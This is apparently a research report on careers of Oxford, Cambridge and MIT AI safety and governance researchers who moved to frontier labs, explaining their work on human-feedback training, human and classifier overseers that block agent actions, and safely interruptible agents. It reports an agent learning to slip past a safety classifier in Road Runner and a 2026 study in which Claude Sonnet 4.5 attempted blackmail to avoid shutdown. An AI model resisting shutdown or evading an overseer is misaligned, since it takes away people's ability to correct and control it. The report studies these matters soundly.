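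The bluntest opposition comes from an EA Forum post, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, whose author always answers "No" when asked whether to work at a frontier lab. The author argues that the labs' main output is research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of the labs is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. The argument applies most strongly to engineers who would make models more capable. It is weaker against someone who would work only on safety, unless that work also helps the company build and sell stronger models, as making a model follow instructions reliably can.

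Chandar and Frazier instead worry that as professors and students leave for the labs, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Sanders and Schneier also value universities as a source of independent criticism, and want them to compete for researchers by offering intellectual freedom and better pay for students and postdocs rather than huge salaries for a few stars. Even if each researcher would be more useful inside a lab, there could still be too few people left outside to check the companies' claims.

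Some people have also left the labs in protest. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) recounts Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI, which she announced in a *New York Times* essay. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes other staff who quit or went public with grave concerns. These departures show that working at a lab doesn't guarantee influence over it. But they are poor evidence of how often insiders fail to influence a lab, because someone who privately persuades a company to change its plans has little reason to publicise it.

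Joining a company seems easiest to justify for experiments that need an unreleased model, and hardest for governance research that might conclude a company should be regulated more tightly or stopped. A researcher could try to get the benefits of both settings by spending a few years at a lab and then returning to a university. But Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, and the census data offer some support for this, since about 70 per cent of the AI researchers who left academia remained in industry over the following five years.

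## Oxford's technical alignment researchers at the labs

Jan Leike has worked at all three frontier labs since he left FHI. He studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, then did a PhD at the Australian National University on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it more of a numerical reward.

He then spent about six months at FHI as a postdoctoral researcher. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, he chose FHI because he expected to keep working on theory. He left after deciding that experiments were more valuable, partly because so few people were doing them, and that DeepMind was a better place for him to work.

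FHI's short contracts do not explain Leike's departure, since they usually ran for much longer than six months. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, says he worked at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021, so he joined DeepMind around the start of 2017. He moved there directly from FHI.

DeepMind's technical safety team was then so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed Leike. He said a year later that the team wanted to hire more people who had a PhD in machine learning and cared about safety, but that there were not enough of them. He already had that kind of PhD when he arrived at Oxford. His six months at FHI can have added only a little to his technical training, although they brought him collaborators. He was still an FHI research associate in 2018, but FHI also gave that title to outside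 collaborators, so it looks more like an affiliation than a joint appointment.

At DeepMind, Jan Leike led the agent alignment team, one of three teams in the technical AGI group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he was head of alignment at OpenAI from 2021. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, took charge of its new Superalignment team. The team had a four-year deadline and planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*.

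Jan Leike co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to his own page and his profile from MATS, a research training programme (*Jan Leike*). However, Fortune (2026) called his colleague Evan Hubinger the company's alignment science lead in September 2026. They may share the job, or Leike's role may have changed, so his exact title in late 2026 is uncertain.

### Training a model on human comparisons

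The work for which Leike is best known dates from his first months at DeepMind. Reinforcement learning needs a formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. A person can easily recognise a backflip, for instance, but would struggle to define one in terms of joint angles and speeds. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the formula with human judgements. Three processes run at the same time:

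1. The agent acts. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from a second neural network, the reward predictor.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. The person can also call a tie or skip the pair.
3. Training adjusts the reward predictor to fit the person's choices so far. The agent then learns from the improved predictor.

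The predictor scores each moment of a clip, and the scores add up to a total for the clip. The difference between two totals gives the chance that a person will prefer one clip:

chance of preferring A = e^(total for A) ÷ (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

If clip A totals 3 and clip B totals 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73 per cent. Training changes the predictor slightly if the person chooses A, but makes a larger correction if they choose B, lowering A's total and raising B's. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

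People also make mistakes when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent in the example to about 71.

With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 human comparisons, the agent did better in the racing game Enduro than a standard agent trained on the game's own score, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

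The method worked badly when all the comparisons came at the start of training. One agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly. Leike explained to Wiblin that as an agent learns, it gets into situations unlike those in the clips people judged. The predictor then gives wrong scores without any indication that they are unreliable, and the agent learns to maximise them. People therefore have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

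In 2017 this kind of research did not need a company's computing budget. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing to train an agent on one Atari game cost about $25, less than the $36 that five hours of human labelling would have cost at the American minimum wage. A full set of experiments takes many such runs, but a university group could have paid for them, so Leike's move is weak evidence that researchers left because universities lacked chips. He mentioned other attractions, including expert colleagues and research engineers whose job was to make the models work.

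The same method later became central to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. Leike writes on his page that he prototyped it at DeepMind and then helped develop OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Ough says it now underlies every major large language model.

Ough also presents Leike's part in it as an example of FHI's early experimental work on alignment. This gives FHI too much credit, because Leike did the work after leaving, and he left because he wanted to do experiments. The basic idea was also not new. Christiano and colleagues say they followed the approach of earlier academic papers, and they claim credit for making it work with much larger neural networks and harder tasks.

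A smaller link to Oxford is through Owain Evans of FHI. In 2016 he wrote a workshop paper with Leike, David Krueger and John Salvatier about an agent that incurs a penalty for observing its reward. The 2017 paper cites it when discussing a better way to choose which clips to show people, but leaves that improvement for later research. Evans also read a draft of the 2017 paper.

### Teaching a program to block catastrophes

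FHI has a stronger claim to *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017), which appeared a month later. It reports an experiment that tried to train agents never to make a serious mistake, even while learning. William Saunders, Girish Sastry and Owain Evans gave the University of Oxford as their affiliation, while Andreas Stuhlmüller was at Stanford. FHI and a Future of Life Institute grant paid for the work, and Leike commented on it.

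An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that an action is disastrous by trying it or something like it, which is acceptable in a video game but not in a car. The Oxford team called an action catastrophic if the agent's overseer would not accept it under any circumstances. For example, a car learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

Their scheme puts a person between the agent and the game:

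1. The agent proposes an action, and the person looks at the game and decides whether the action would be catastrophic.
2. If it would, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The system records every situation, every proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. A classifier, which is a program that sorts examples into categories, learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set it to block doubtful actions, because letting one catastrophe through is worse than stopping some harmless moves.
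5. The person leaves, and the classifier oversees the agent from then on.

Saunders and Sastry did the watching themselves, for about four and a half hours with the games slowed down. The classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Since nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, the team chose one for each game:

| Game | Catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
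| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The chosen catastrophes were fairly easy to prevent, because a player could avoid each one by changing course at the last moment, and the overseer did not need to be good at the games. Many real accidents begin with a much earlier mistake, so blocking the final action would come too late to stop them.

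The team also tested whether punishment alone would work, by giving an agent a very large penalty for each catastrophe without blocking its actions. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but it never stopped completely. In Pong, this seems to have been because the agent gradually forgot about the penalty while avoiding the forbidden zone, and had to try the zone again. Even after it had mastered the game, its chance of choosing a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action, the attempts stopped.

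In Road Runner, agents can score more points by dying at exactly the right time, because they then replay part of the easy first level. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked so different from the training examples that the classifier apparently failed to flag it as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but did not prevent every death.

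### The cost of a human overseer

Saunders and colleagues were frank that the method would not scale up, and they gave a formula for the time a person would have to spend:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong the person took 0.8 seconds over each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the classifier needed 120 catastrophes to learn from:

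0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The time was short only because an untrained agent blunders so often. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with many separate rooms, the team estimated at least a year. A safer agent therefore takes much longer to supervise in this way, which is a drawback for a method intended to make agents safe.

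Robotics researchers have continued to work on human intervention. *Trial without Error* later appeared at an academic conference on autonomous agents, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites it. The human workload is still a problem nine years later. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing systems generally still rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and correct it. It proposes a second agent that learns to do all of this during training, with a person standing by as a last resort.

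### Saunders at OpenAI

Saunders joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021, the year Leike became head of alignment. The move was indirect, since it came four years after the Oxford paper. According to *William Saunders*, a staff page from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, he had worked at Google and Ought before OpenAI. The 2017 paper does not state his post at Oxford, so it does not show whether FHI had trained him for years or supported him for a single project.

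Saunders's early work at OpenAI was on a problem closely related to the one he had encountered in Oxford. In *William Saunders*, a short account of his career, he says he worked on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose output is too difficult or plentiful to check unaided. His team trained language models to write critiques pointing out mistakes in other models' answers. In the Atari experiments a classifier had eventually replaced the human overseer, whereas with critiques a person can still make the final judgement but no longer has to find every error alone. Saunders does not say that one project led to the other.

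He then moved into interpretability. He developed a method in which one language model writes explanations of another's features (internal patterns). He later managed four people who built a tool for examining these features, and OpenAI released the tool publicly. None of this resembles the 2017 paper, so a good part of his work at OpenAI had no obvious source in his Oxford research.

Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024. Tangermann quotes him in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* as saying he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI". He thought the company was putting profit ahead of safety. He later joined METR and has since left. He would still count towards the lab share defined at the start, although he spent only three years at a lab.

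### Armstrong's work with DeepMind

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, is about agents that people sometimes need to stop. If each interruption reduces the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A more capable agent might learn to prevent people from interrupting it.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted interruptions to have no effect on the behaviour that the agent eventually learns. Whether this is possible depends on how the agent estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms do so differently:

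Q-learning: value = reward now + discounted value of the best next action

Sarsa: value = reward now + discounted value of the next action actually taken

If people often halt a delivery robot in a busy yard, Sarsa includes the halts in its estimate, so the yard seems a worse route than it is and the robot learns to go another way. Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken next, so the halts do not lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof covers what an agent learns in the long run if it explores enough, but not how it behaves early in training.

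The Atari team wanted almost the opposite, and penalised the agent for each blocked action so that it would stop attempting catastrophic ones. Both approaches make sense, but for different kinds of intervention. A car should learn from an instructor who grabs the wheel to save a pedestrian, but it should not learn to avoid a street because its owner happened to switch it off there.

Armstrong could do this work from Oxford because it was mathematics and needed very little computing power. The arrangement was not unusual. Leike told Wiblin in 2018 that DeepMind's safety researchers collaborated with FHI. Armstrong later co-founded a start-up instead of joining DeepMind.

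### Evans and a test of truthfulness

Owain Evans had much the same opportunities as Leike but continued his experimental research at FHI after Leike left. He was attending FHI seminars by May 2012, according to a caption in Sandberg's history. He wrote a paper with Leike in 2016 and worked on the Atari experiments the following year. With Katja Grace and others, he also helped start the project that became AI Impacts, which collects expert views on the future of AI.

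His best-known work from this later period is TruthfulQA, which he created with two of FHI's research scholars. It is a set of questions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A language model learns from human writing, so it may repeat the popular answer instead of the true one. When the test appeared in 2021, larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones, probably because they were better at imitating their training text.

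Ough reports that major developers still use the TruthfulQA benchmark, so Evans influenced how companies test their models while he was working at a university. He could do this because a benchmark like TruthfulQA needs only a model's answers, which outsiders can usually get once a company releases the model.

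## Oxford's AI governance researchers at the labs

Several of FHI's AI governance researchers went to work at OpenAI or DeepMind, although their research needed little of the companies' computing power. Most had trained in politics, law or policy. The companies had many people who could build AI models but few who had studied how governments, rivals and the public might respond to them.

### How the governance programme grew

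Allan Dafoe, who set up the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2017, came from Yale, where he had studied peace between great powers and how concern for reputation and honour can lead states into war, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page. He was already working with FHI before he joined it. In December 2016, he released a working paper on policy for superintelligent machines with Nick Bostrom and Carrick Flynn, an FHI project manager, according to the *FHI Annual Review 2016*.

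Dafoe drafted a research agenda in July 2017 and published the full version, *AI Governance*, in 2018. It collected questions that might prove pivotal and pointed newcomers to existing literature. Sandberg writes that the field now had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI".

The programme left the technical problems of building safe AI to others. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), its researchers worked with politicians, corporate leaders and machine learning engineers as well as social scientists, so their work involved getting to know people at the labs.

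GovAI reported five full-time researchers in its annual report for 2018. That number rose to seven in 2019 and nine in 2020, while its network of affiliates grew from 16 in 2019 to 21 in 2020. Apart from FHI's large grant from Open Philanthropy, the programme had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute. GovAI was FHI's largest team by the time it left Oxford, although nine researchers were less than a quarter of FHI's staff at its peak.

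### What the researchers could offer a company

The team studied unusually practical subjects for an institute in a philosophy faculty. The political scientist Baobao Zhang and Dafoe worked with the polling firm YouGov to survey 2,000 Americans about AI. Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI strategy and built an index to compare countries' potential in AI. Jade Leung wrote the programme's first doctoral thesis, on how control over a strategic technology shifts as the technology matures, using aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography as cases.

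Peter Cihon studied the international bodies that write technical standards for AI. He found that leading AI research organisations shared his concerns about safety but, in GovAI's summary, were "conspicuously absent" from the standards work. That is fairly direct evidence that the labs lacked people to do this work.

Cullen O'Keefe wrote about competition law, which matters to any lab that wants its rivals to slow down with it, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can be illegal. In older research, Dafoe and two colleagues studied when one state believes another's assurances in a dispute. A lab that promises to put safety before profit has much the same problem being believed, since outsiders can't easily tell whether the promise is sincere.

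Some of the researchers worked with company staff long before they changed employer. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper on building machines that can cooperate with people and each other, has Dafoe as its first author. Six of his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, according to GovAI's report for that year.

### Brundage, O'Keefe, Leung, Dafoe and Shevlane

Miles Brundage was the first of these researchers to join a lab. In 2016 he was at FHI, building a mathematical model of how openly AI developers should share their work, and by 2018 he was at OpenAI. OpenAI was probably his main employer, because GovAI's 2019 report lists him among its research affiliates, though it gives his affiliation as "GovAI & OpenAI". Girish Sastry, who had helped run FHI's Atari experiments, also joined OpenAI. Brundage later led OpenAI's policy research and then advised it on its readiness for AGI.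 He left in October 2024 and founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

GovAI published O'Keefe's report on legal tools for agreements that must survive great upheaval in 2019, and he was at OpenAI by 2020. He is the hardest of the five to classify as trained by FHI, because GovAI describes him as an affiliate. He is now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, according to GovAI's *Team* page.

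Leung helped to found GovAI and became its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung* page. She left in 2020. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, first as an adviser on governance and policy, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). BusinessCloud reports that she became governance lead in June 2022. It also quotes Matt Clifford, her predecessor as the prime minister's adviser, who credits her with experience in venture capital, labs and government. If she worked in venture capital between Oxford and OpenAI, her move was indirect.

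In October 2023 Leung became chief technology officer of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. From August 2025 she split her time between the institute and advising the prime minister on AI. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), a Cabinet Office news release dated 23 September, lists her newest posts as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She has now worked in government for about three years, and at OpenAI she can have spent at most slightly less than that.

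Dafoe was still directing GovAI from Oxford at the end of 2020 and moved to DeepMind around the time of the spin-out. His first known role there was lead of the long-term strategy and governance team, according to CSER's *Allan Dafoe* page. By July 2024 he was director of frontier safety and governance, and he is now senior director of frontier strategy and governance.

Toby Shevlane joined GovAI as a researcher in 2019 and studied whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it. He was at DeepMind by 2023. He has since co-founded Mantic, which uses AI to make forecasts, and is its chief executive.

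Dafoe is therefore the only one of the five still at a frontier lab, whereas most of the AI researchers in the American census data who left academia stayed in industry. Five people are too few to show that governance researchers stay at a different rate, and Shevlane's start-up would also count as industry. But a governance researcher who leaves a lab has more potential employers than an engineer who needs thousands of chips, because governments and non-profits also want governance skills.

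The same 2020 intake at GovAI included two visiting senior fellows, both experts on international relations. Joslyn Barnhart is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Robert Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who became well known after OpenAI fired him in April 2024, does not fit easily in this group. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised internships in AI policy and governance, but GovAI's annual reports for 2018 to 2020 do not mention him. His better-documented Oxford research was on economic growth, with the neighbouring Global Priorities Institute. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, before joining OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023. Even if he interned at FHI, that would be weak evidence that FHI trained him for a technical alignment team.

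### Nine people in a photograph

Sandberg's history of FHI includes a photograph from the programme's 2017 launch, and the caption names nine people. They are a small cohort, not selected for their later careers.

| Person | Later posts | Worked at a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya Singh | FHI operations until June 2022 | Unknown |
| Ben Garfinkel | Executive director of GovAI | No |
| Nick Bostrom | FHI until it closed, then the Macrostrategy Research Initiative | No |
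| Baobao Zhang | Associate professor at Syracuse University | No |
| Carrick Flynn | CSET by 2020; ran for the US Congress in 2022 | Unknown |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, then the British government | Yes |
| Allan Dafoe | DeepMind | Yes |
| Roxanne Heston | CSET by 2019 | Unknown |
| Laura Pomarius | None found | Unknown |

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington that advises on security policy. Flynn and Heston count as unknown because either could have joined a lab after the last post the table lists for them.

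lower bound = 2 ÷ 9 ≈ 22 per cent

upper bound = (2 + 4) ÷ 9 ≈ 67 per cent

The bounds fall on either side of one half, so it is unclear from this cohort whether most of the programme's first members went to labs. If any two of the four unknowns never worked at a lab, the upper bound would fall to 4 out of 9, or 44 per cent. That seems the likelier result, since Flynn and Heston were both last known to be in Washington policy jobs.

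Even a complete count would be weak evidence about governance researchers in general, because the photograph includes only whoever was in the room. Bostrom ran the whole institute, and Singh had just joined its staff, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update July 2017* (2017). Neither was an obvious recruit for a lab's policy team. The photograph doesn't include Brundage, who soon went to OpenAI, or Ding, who became a professor at George Washington University. O'Keefe and Shevlane had not yet arrived. People who join a programme at its launch may also differ from later recruits, since they have a better chance of running it and attracting a company's attention.

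With nine people, each career changes the lab share by 11 percentage points. Choosing the people differently changes it much more. The share is 100 per cent for the five researchers whose careers are described above, because they were chosen for having gone to labs.

### The report on malicious use

Brundage was the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop FHI held in 2017 and appeared in February 2018. His co-authors included Shahar Avin of CSER, Garfinkel from the governance programme, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. In its 2018 report, GovAI says that it and FHI "incubated and largely prepared" the work. More than 50 news outlets covered the paper.

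Brundage and his co-authors expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new kinds of attack possible. One of their examples was spear phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone with a message written specially for them. Without AI, the criminal has to research each victim, which limits the number of attacks. A program that did the research and the writing could send thousands of convincing messages for very little money.

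They also considered physical attacks, such as drone strikes, and political ones, such as fake videos and automated surveillance. They wanted governments to work closely with technical researchers, and the researchers to think about misuse before publishing. They took their methods from computer security, where firms pay friendly experts to attack their systems, known as red teaming, and people who find a flaw often tell the manufacturer privately so that it can fix the flaw before criminals hear about it.

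Shevlane and Dafoe later questioned how far the comparison with computer security holds. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the manufacturer can write a patch and send it to every user. They argued that disclosing AI research may not help defenders in the same way. Publishing a better way to generate fake news articles, for instance, helps propagandists immediately, but no software patch can stop readers from believing the articles.

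### Proposals that the labs adopted

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to deceive others on a large scale. It released the full model that November. Three of the announcement's seven authors (Brundage, Clark and Amodei) had worked on the malicious-use report.

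That is good evidence that the report and OpenAI's release policy were connected, but weak evidence that OpenAI got the idea from Oxford. Clark and Amodei were at OpenAI before the report came out, and may have brought the company's concerns to Oxford as much as they brought Oxford's to the company. Red teaming is also now routine at the labs, though they could have borrowed it directly from computer security.

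Testing for dangerous abilities has a clearer link to the governance researchers. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Shevlane and co-authors including Leung, Garfinkel and Dafoe, proposed that developers check whether a powerful model could do serious harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks, and whether it tends to use such abilities. A model that can write malicious code but reliably refuses needs different safeguards from one that writes it for anyone. The safeguards for a model that refuses include protection against thieves who could retrain it.

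Google DeepMind adopted a policy of this general kind, the Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024. It tests models for specified dangerous abilities and strengthens its safeguards when a model comes close to having them. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar policies. Dafoe, who founded an academic programme to study how to govern AI, describes his job at Google DeepMind in July 2024 in *Select Recorded Talks* as overseeing dangerous capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation as well as policy. Technical researchers outside Oxford were developing similar tests at the time, so GovAI's alumni deserve only part of the credit.

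Brundage also led a project at OpenAI on how developers could let outsiders check their claims about safety and privacy. The resulting report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), had 59 authors, including three GovAI researchers and six GovAI affiliates. Two years earlier, OpenAI staff had helped to write a report organised at Oxford.

### The windfall clause

The windfall clause would require much more of a company. O'Keefe, Cihon, Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung and Dafoe proposed it in a paper for a conference in early 2020. Before anyone knows which firm will succeed, an AI firm would promise to give away a substantial share of its profits if it ever captured an extremely large share of the world economy.

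One way to write such a promise is to use bands, as an income tax does. Suppose a firm agrees to give away nothing from its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1 per cent of any profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20 per cent of anything above that. These rates are invented for illustration. In a world economy of $100 trillion, the first threshold is a tenth of 1 per cent of everything produced in a year. A firm with a profit of $50 billion would pay nothing. One with a profit of $2 trillion would pay:

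(1% × $900 billion) + (20% × $1 trillion) = $9 billion + $200 billion = $209 billion

The firm would keep almost 90 per cent of its profit. The promise is also cheap to make early on. If the firm thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year, and no chance of reaching the first threshold otherwise, the expected cost for that year is $209 million. In return, it might gain some public trust or find it easier to hire people who worry about where the money will go.

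If the firm won, it would have a $209 billion incentive to escape its commitment, and perhaps more power than the courts that are supposed to enforce it. It could also reduce its reported profit by spending more on data centres. A firm that signed alone might find it harder to raise money than rivals that had promised nothing, which is a reason to want all the leading developers to sign together.

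According to GovAI, the proposal inspired the Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with charities and academics. Three of the paper's six authors worked at a frontier lab at some point, but none of the three labs appears to have adopted a windfall clause. Those authors may have argued for it in private and lost, or their jobs may have given them no say in how their companies shared profits.

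Cost is probably why labs adopted other policies but not the windfall clause. A company can test its models or delay a release, learn something useful, and change the policy later. A windfall clause works only if the company can't back out when the sums become enormous.

OpenAI's old limit on investors' returns came closest to the idea. From 2019, its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the OpenAI non-profit. The limit depended on each investor's return rather than the company's share of the world economy, and OpenAI announced it before the windfall paper appeared. OpenAI abandoned the limit when it restructured in 2025.

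## Moves from Cambridge and MIT

Cambridge's centres are linked to the labs mainly through established academics who kept a university post when they joined a company. Those who moved from MIT were mostly students who had learned to study the internal workings of language models. Neither pattern closely resembles Oxford's, where most junior researchers had to find a new job when a short contract ended. Few people moved from either Cambridge or MIT, and some of the evidence comes from web pages that may be years out of date.

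### Henry Shevlin's two jobs

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at CFI, is the clearest recent case. He announced on 13 April 2026 that he would join Google DeepMind in May, according to Ta Nea's *Η Google DeepMind προσέλαβε φιλόσοφο για να διερευνήσει τη συνείδηση των μηχανών* (2026), a Greek news report. His job title at DeepMind is "Philosopher".

Shevlin had been at CFI since May 2017. Before that he studied classics and then philosophy at Oxford, and wrote a doctorate at the City University of New York on consciousness and short-term memory. *Henry Shevlin CV* (Shevlin, 2026) also lists an FHI thesis prize that he shared in 2015. CFI made him a senior researcher in 2021 and associate director for education in 2023. His nine years there gave him more time to develop a speciality in one place than most people at FHI had.

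"I'll continue my research & teaching at Cambridge part-time," Shevlin wrote in his announcement, which the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted. *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, in the university's student newspaper, Varsity, describes the same arrangement. Cambridge therefore keeps an associate director who has supervised more than 30 master's dissertations since 2023. DeepMind gets a specialist who still spends part of his time among academics outside Google, and Shevlin has a university job to fall back on if the company loses interest in philosophy.

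Cambridge lost Shevlin as director of CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme in June 2026, a month after he started at DeepMind. He had held the role since April 2023. Neither employer appears to have published how he divides his week. If he works four days for DeepMind and one for Cambridge, CFI has lost most of his working time, but it has lost very little if the split is the other way round. The lab share counts him as one full move in either case, so it can overstate what a centre loses through joint appointments.

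In 2022, before he took the job, Google gave him $50,000 for work on language models, empathy and mentalising (working out what someone else is thinking).

### What he works on at DeepMind

Shevlin's remit covers machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI systems, and readiness for AGI. He calls a system conscious if it feels like something to be that system, so a program could be extremely capable without being conscious.

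Two papers he published at CFI in 2021 illustrate the expertise DeepMind hired. *Non-human Consciousness and the Specificity Problem* is about how much detail a theory of consciousness should include. Suppose a theory holds that a mind is conscious when it makes information widely available to its different parts. If this has to happen exactly as it does in a human brain, the theory rules out octopuses, but if any sharing of information is enough, an office computer network might qualify. Studying humans alone can't show how much detail to require.

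In *How Could We Know When a Robot Was a Moral Patient?*, Shevlin asks when people should care about a machine for its own sake. He suggests comparing the machine's mental abilities with those of beings whose interests people already take seriously. A robot whose mind worked much like a dog's would have a claim to similar treatment. This comparison can be made without first solving the problem of consciousness, but someone still has to decide which abilities matter.

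Two Oxford-trained researchers, Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, both formerly of FHI, worked on the same subject. In 2023 they led a report by 19 researchers that proposed checking AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Asking a chatbot whether it is conscious is no use, because it has learned from human writing how a conscious being would answer. According to NDTV's *Why Google, Other Tech Giants Are Taking AI 'Feelings' Seriously*, the group concluded that the systems it examined did not appear to be conscious, but found no obvious technical barrier to building a system with some of the features. Long later co-founded Eleos AI Research, a non-profit in Berkeley.

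Some of these questions also affect safety. Ta Nea describes a 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers found 171 patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as happiness and fear. In one experiment, when they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. The researchers stressed that this didn't show the model felt anything, but a company would still want to know about a pattern that makes blackmail more likely.

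The relationships part of Shevlin's job has also become less abstract, as AI agents have been emailing him on their own initiative since early 2026, some to discuss consciousness and others to ask for work. One offered to sell him a daily diary entry for $25, according to *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* profile from November. Shevlin told the newspaper he thought there was roughly a 20 per cent chance that existing models have some form of consciousness.

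Shevlin also told the *Financial Times* why he works inside a company. NDTV quotes him as saying that when the audience is the people who build models or write policies for releasing them, "a really good lecture could result in actual product changes". Safety researchers make much the same case for joining a lab. Shevlin had been at DeepMind for only six months when he said this, and he was describing a possible effect rather than a product change he had already brought about.

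In September 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, called on companies to remove speculation about AI consciousness from training documents. He fears that a model trained to believe it has interests of its own could become harder to control or switch off. His criticism was aimed at Anthropic and concerned what models learn, not what company philosophers study. Shevlin thinks it would be a mistake to build a conscious machine deliberately at this stage, and compares it to adopting a pet without knowing how to look after it.

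### Philosophers from outside the Cambridge centres

The philosopher Iason Gabriel has worked at DeepMind since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. For a time he was the only philosopher at any frontier lab. Faisal calls Shevlin DeepMind's first in-house philosopher, but only the job title is new.

Gabriel came from Oxford but not from FHI. He taught political theory as a fellow of St John's College and did crisis work for the United Nations in Sudan and Lebanon. *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, the Center for Genetics and Society's extract from a *Guardian* profile, mentions that he also wrote about the ethical blind spots of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to FHI.

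At DeepMind, Gabriel wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which asks whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree. He looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, because he doubts that anyone can settle the question by finding the one true morality and programming it in. He could have done this work at St John's, but he would have had much less chance to discuss it with DeepMind engineers.

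Amanda Askell earned a doctorate in philosophy at New York University and worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, where she was first author of a 2021 paper on alignment. She helps shape Claude's personality and ethical behaviour, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness*. Her work affects the product much more directly than most philosophy does, because she can help change how Anthropic trains Claude if it flatters users or lectures them about ethics.

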